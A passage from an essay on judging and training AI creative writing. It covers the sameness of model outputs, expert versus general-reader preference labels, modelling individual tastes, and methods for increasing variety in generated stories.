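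Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison, since two poems about the sea will resemble each other more than either resembles a cake recipe, whoever writes them. Even among answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so nobody can say how much more alike the models' answers are than people's would be.

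Schaeffer and colleagues still found a river in 80.5% of 750 newer metaphors about time, and a less obvious comparison, of time to a pickpocket, in 123 of them. A reader who saw the pickpocket comparison once could reasonably call it fresh, while someone who had read all 750 metaphors could not, so the two would disagree about it even if they had exactly the same taste.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which studied real conversations with chatbots, reports that users prefer repetitive and generic stories. Many write long, detailed requests and return to the same narrative repeatedly. It would be odd to say that a model had tricked these people into accepting what they had described in such detail. However, they chose to get their fiction from a chatbot, so they may tolerate repetition better than most readers. Those who repeat a favourite story on purpose have also chosen the repetition,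 unlike a reader who keeps finding a character named Elara in stories she hoped would be new.

### What each diagnosis recommends for training

If general readers are misled, the developer should train on expert labels. Wen and colleagues say that expert verdicts made without a time limit are too expensive for large-scale training, but the expense may be manageable for literature. Three experts who spent four minutes on each of 10,794 pairs, the number in Jia and colleagues' collection, would need about 2,200 hours, or a little over a year of one person's full-time work. The greater risk is to readers. If they are not misled, a model trained on expert labels will replace prose that many people enjoy with prose that a small group of writers thinks they should enjoy. It would also learn that group's blind spots.

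Developers may be able to avoid part of this choice. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, both groups of readers tended to prefer the excerpts from fine-tuned models, though no expert had labelled anything for the training. Fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author. The result concerns short imitations of established writers. Authors have also brought dozens of lawsuits over the use of their books to train AI systems.

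If tastes merely differ, averaging everyone's votes into one reward is a mistake, and the developer should model different tastes separately. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that groups of readers consistently give weight to different features of a text. General readers fell mostly into one group, while writing students were spread more evenly between two. Jia and colleagues built a reward model that scores texts by a stated criterion, such as a preference for concise answers. It picked the answer that fitted the criterion 97.3% of the time. That figure overstates how well the method would work for real readers, because another language model wrote each criterion after seeing both answers. Real readers would have to describe their taste before seeing the text, which many people can't do.

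The alternative is to learn a person's taste from what she reads and chooses, and the main problem with this is privacy. Jia and colleagues consider it impractical to collect enough comparisons from each user to rank models by her taste, because the data are sensitive and so many comparisons would be needed. A model of her present taste may also keep giving her what she already likes, so someone who would have come to enjoy difficult fiction might never see any.

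If parts of a verdict can be wrong, developers should collect longer and repeated judgments, with the readers' reasons. The main drawback is the time this takes. Someone who reads a 450-word excerpt in two minutes would need about 27 minutes to read two 3,000-word stories. Reading both again a week later brings the total to 53 minutes, compared with four minutes for a pair of excerpts, so the same reading time would produce about one-thirteenth as many verdicts. A developer could save time by collecting quick votes from many people and asking only some of them to reread. If those people regularly regretted choosing stories with a certain fault, the developer could lower the reward for all stories with that fault.

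None of these changes would fix the sameness of a model's writing if raters still judged one text at a time. The most direct remedy is to show people several stories from the same model and ask which set they prefer, but this multiplies the reading. Other methods avoid the extra reading by adjusting the training automatically. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several, including one that keeps good but rare answers and another that rewards novelty and surprise. But a computer can measure how unusual a sentence is more easily than whether it makes sense. GPT models gave high marks to Heilig's nonsense, which suggests that an automatic judge of quality may not notice when unusual writing is meaningless.

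Users can also ask for variety. Zhang and colleagues requested five answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability, and this increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, for lists of short answers, this method was no better than simply asking for many at once. With either method, someone has to read the extra stories and pick one.
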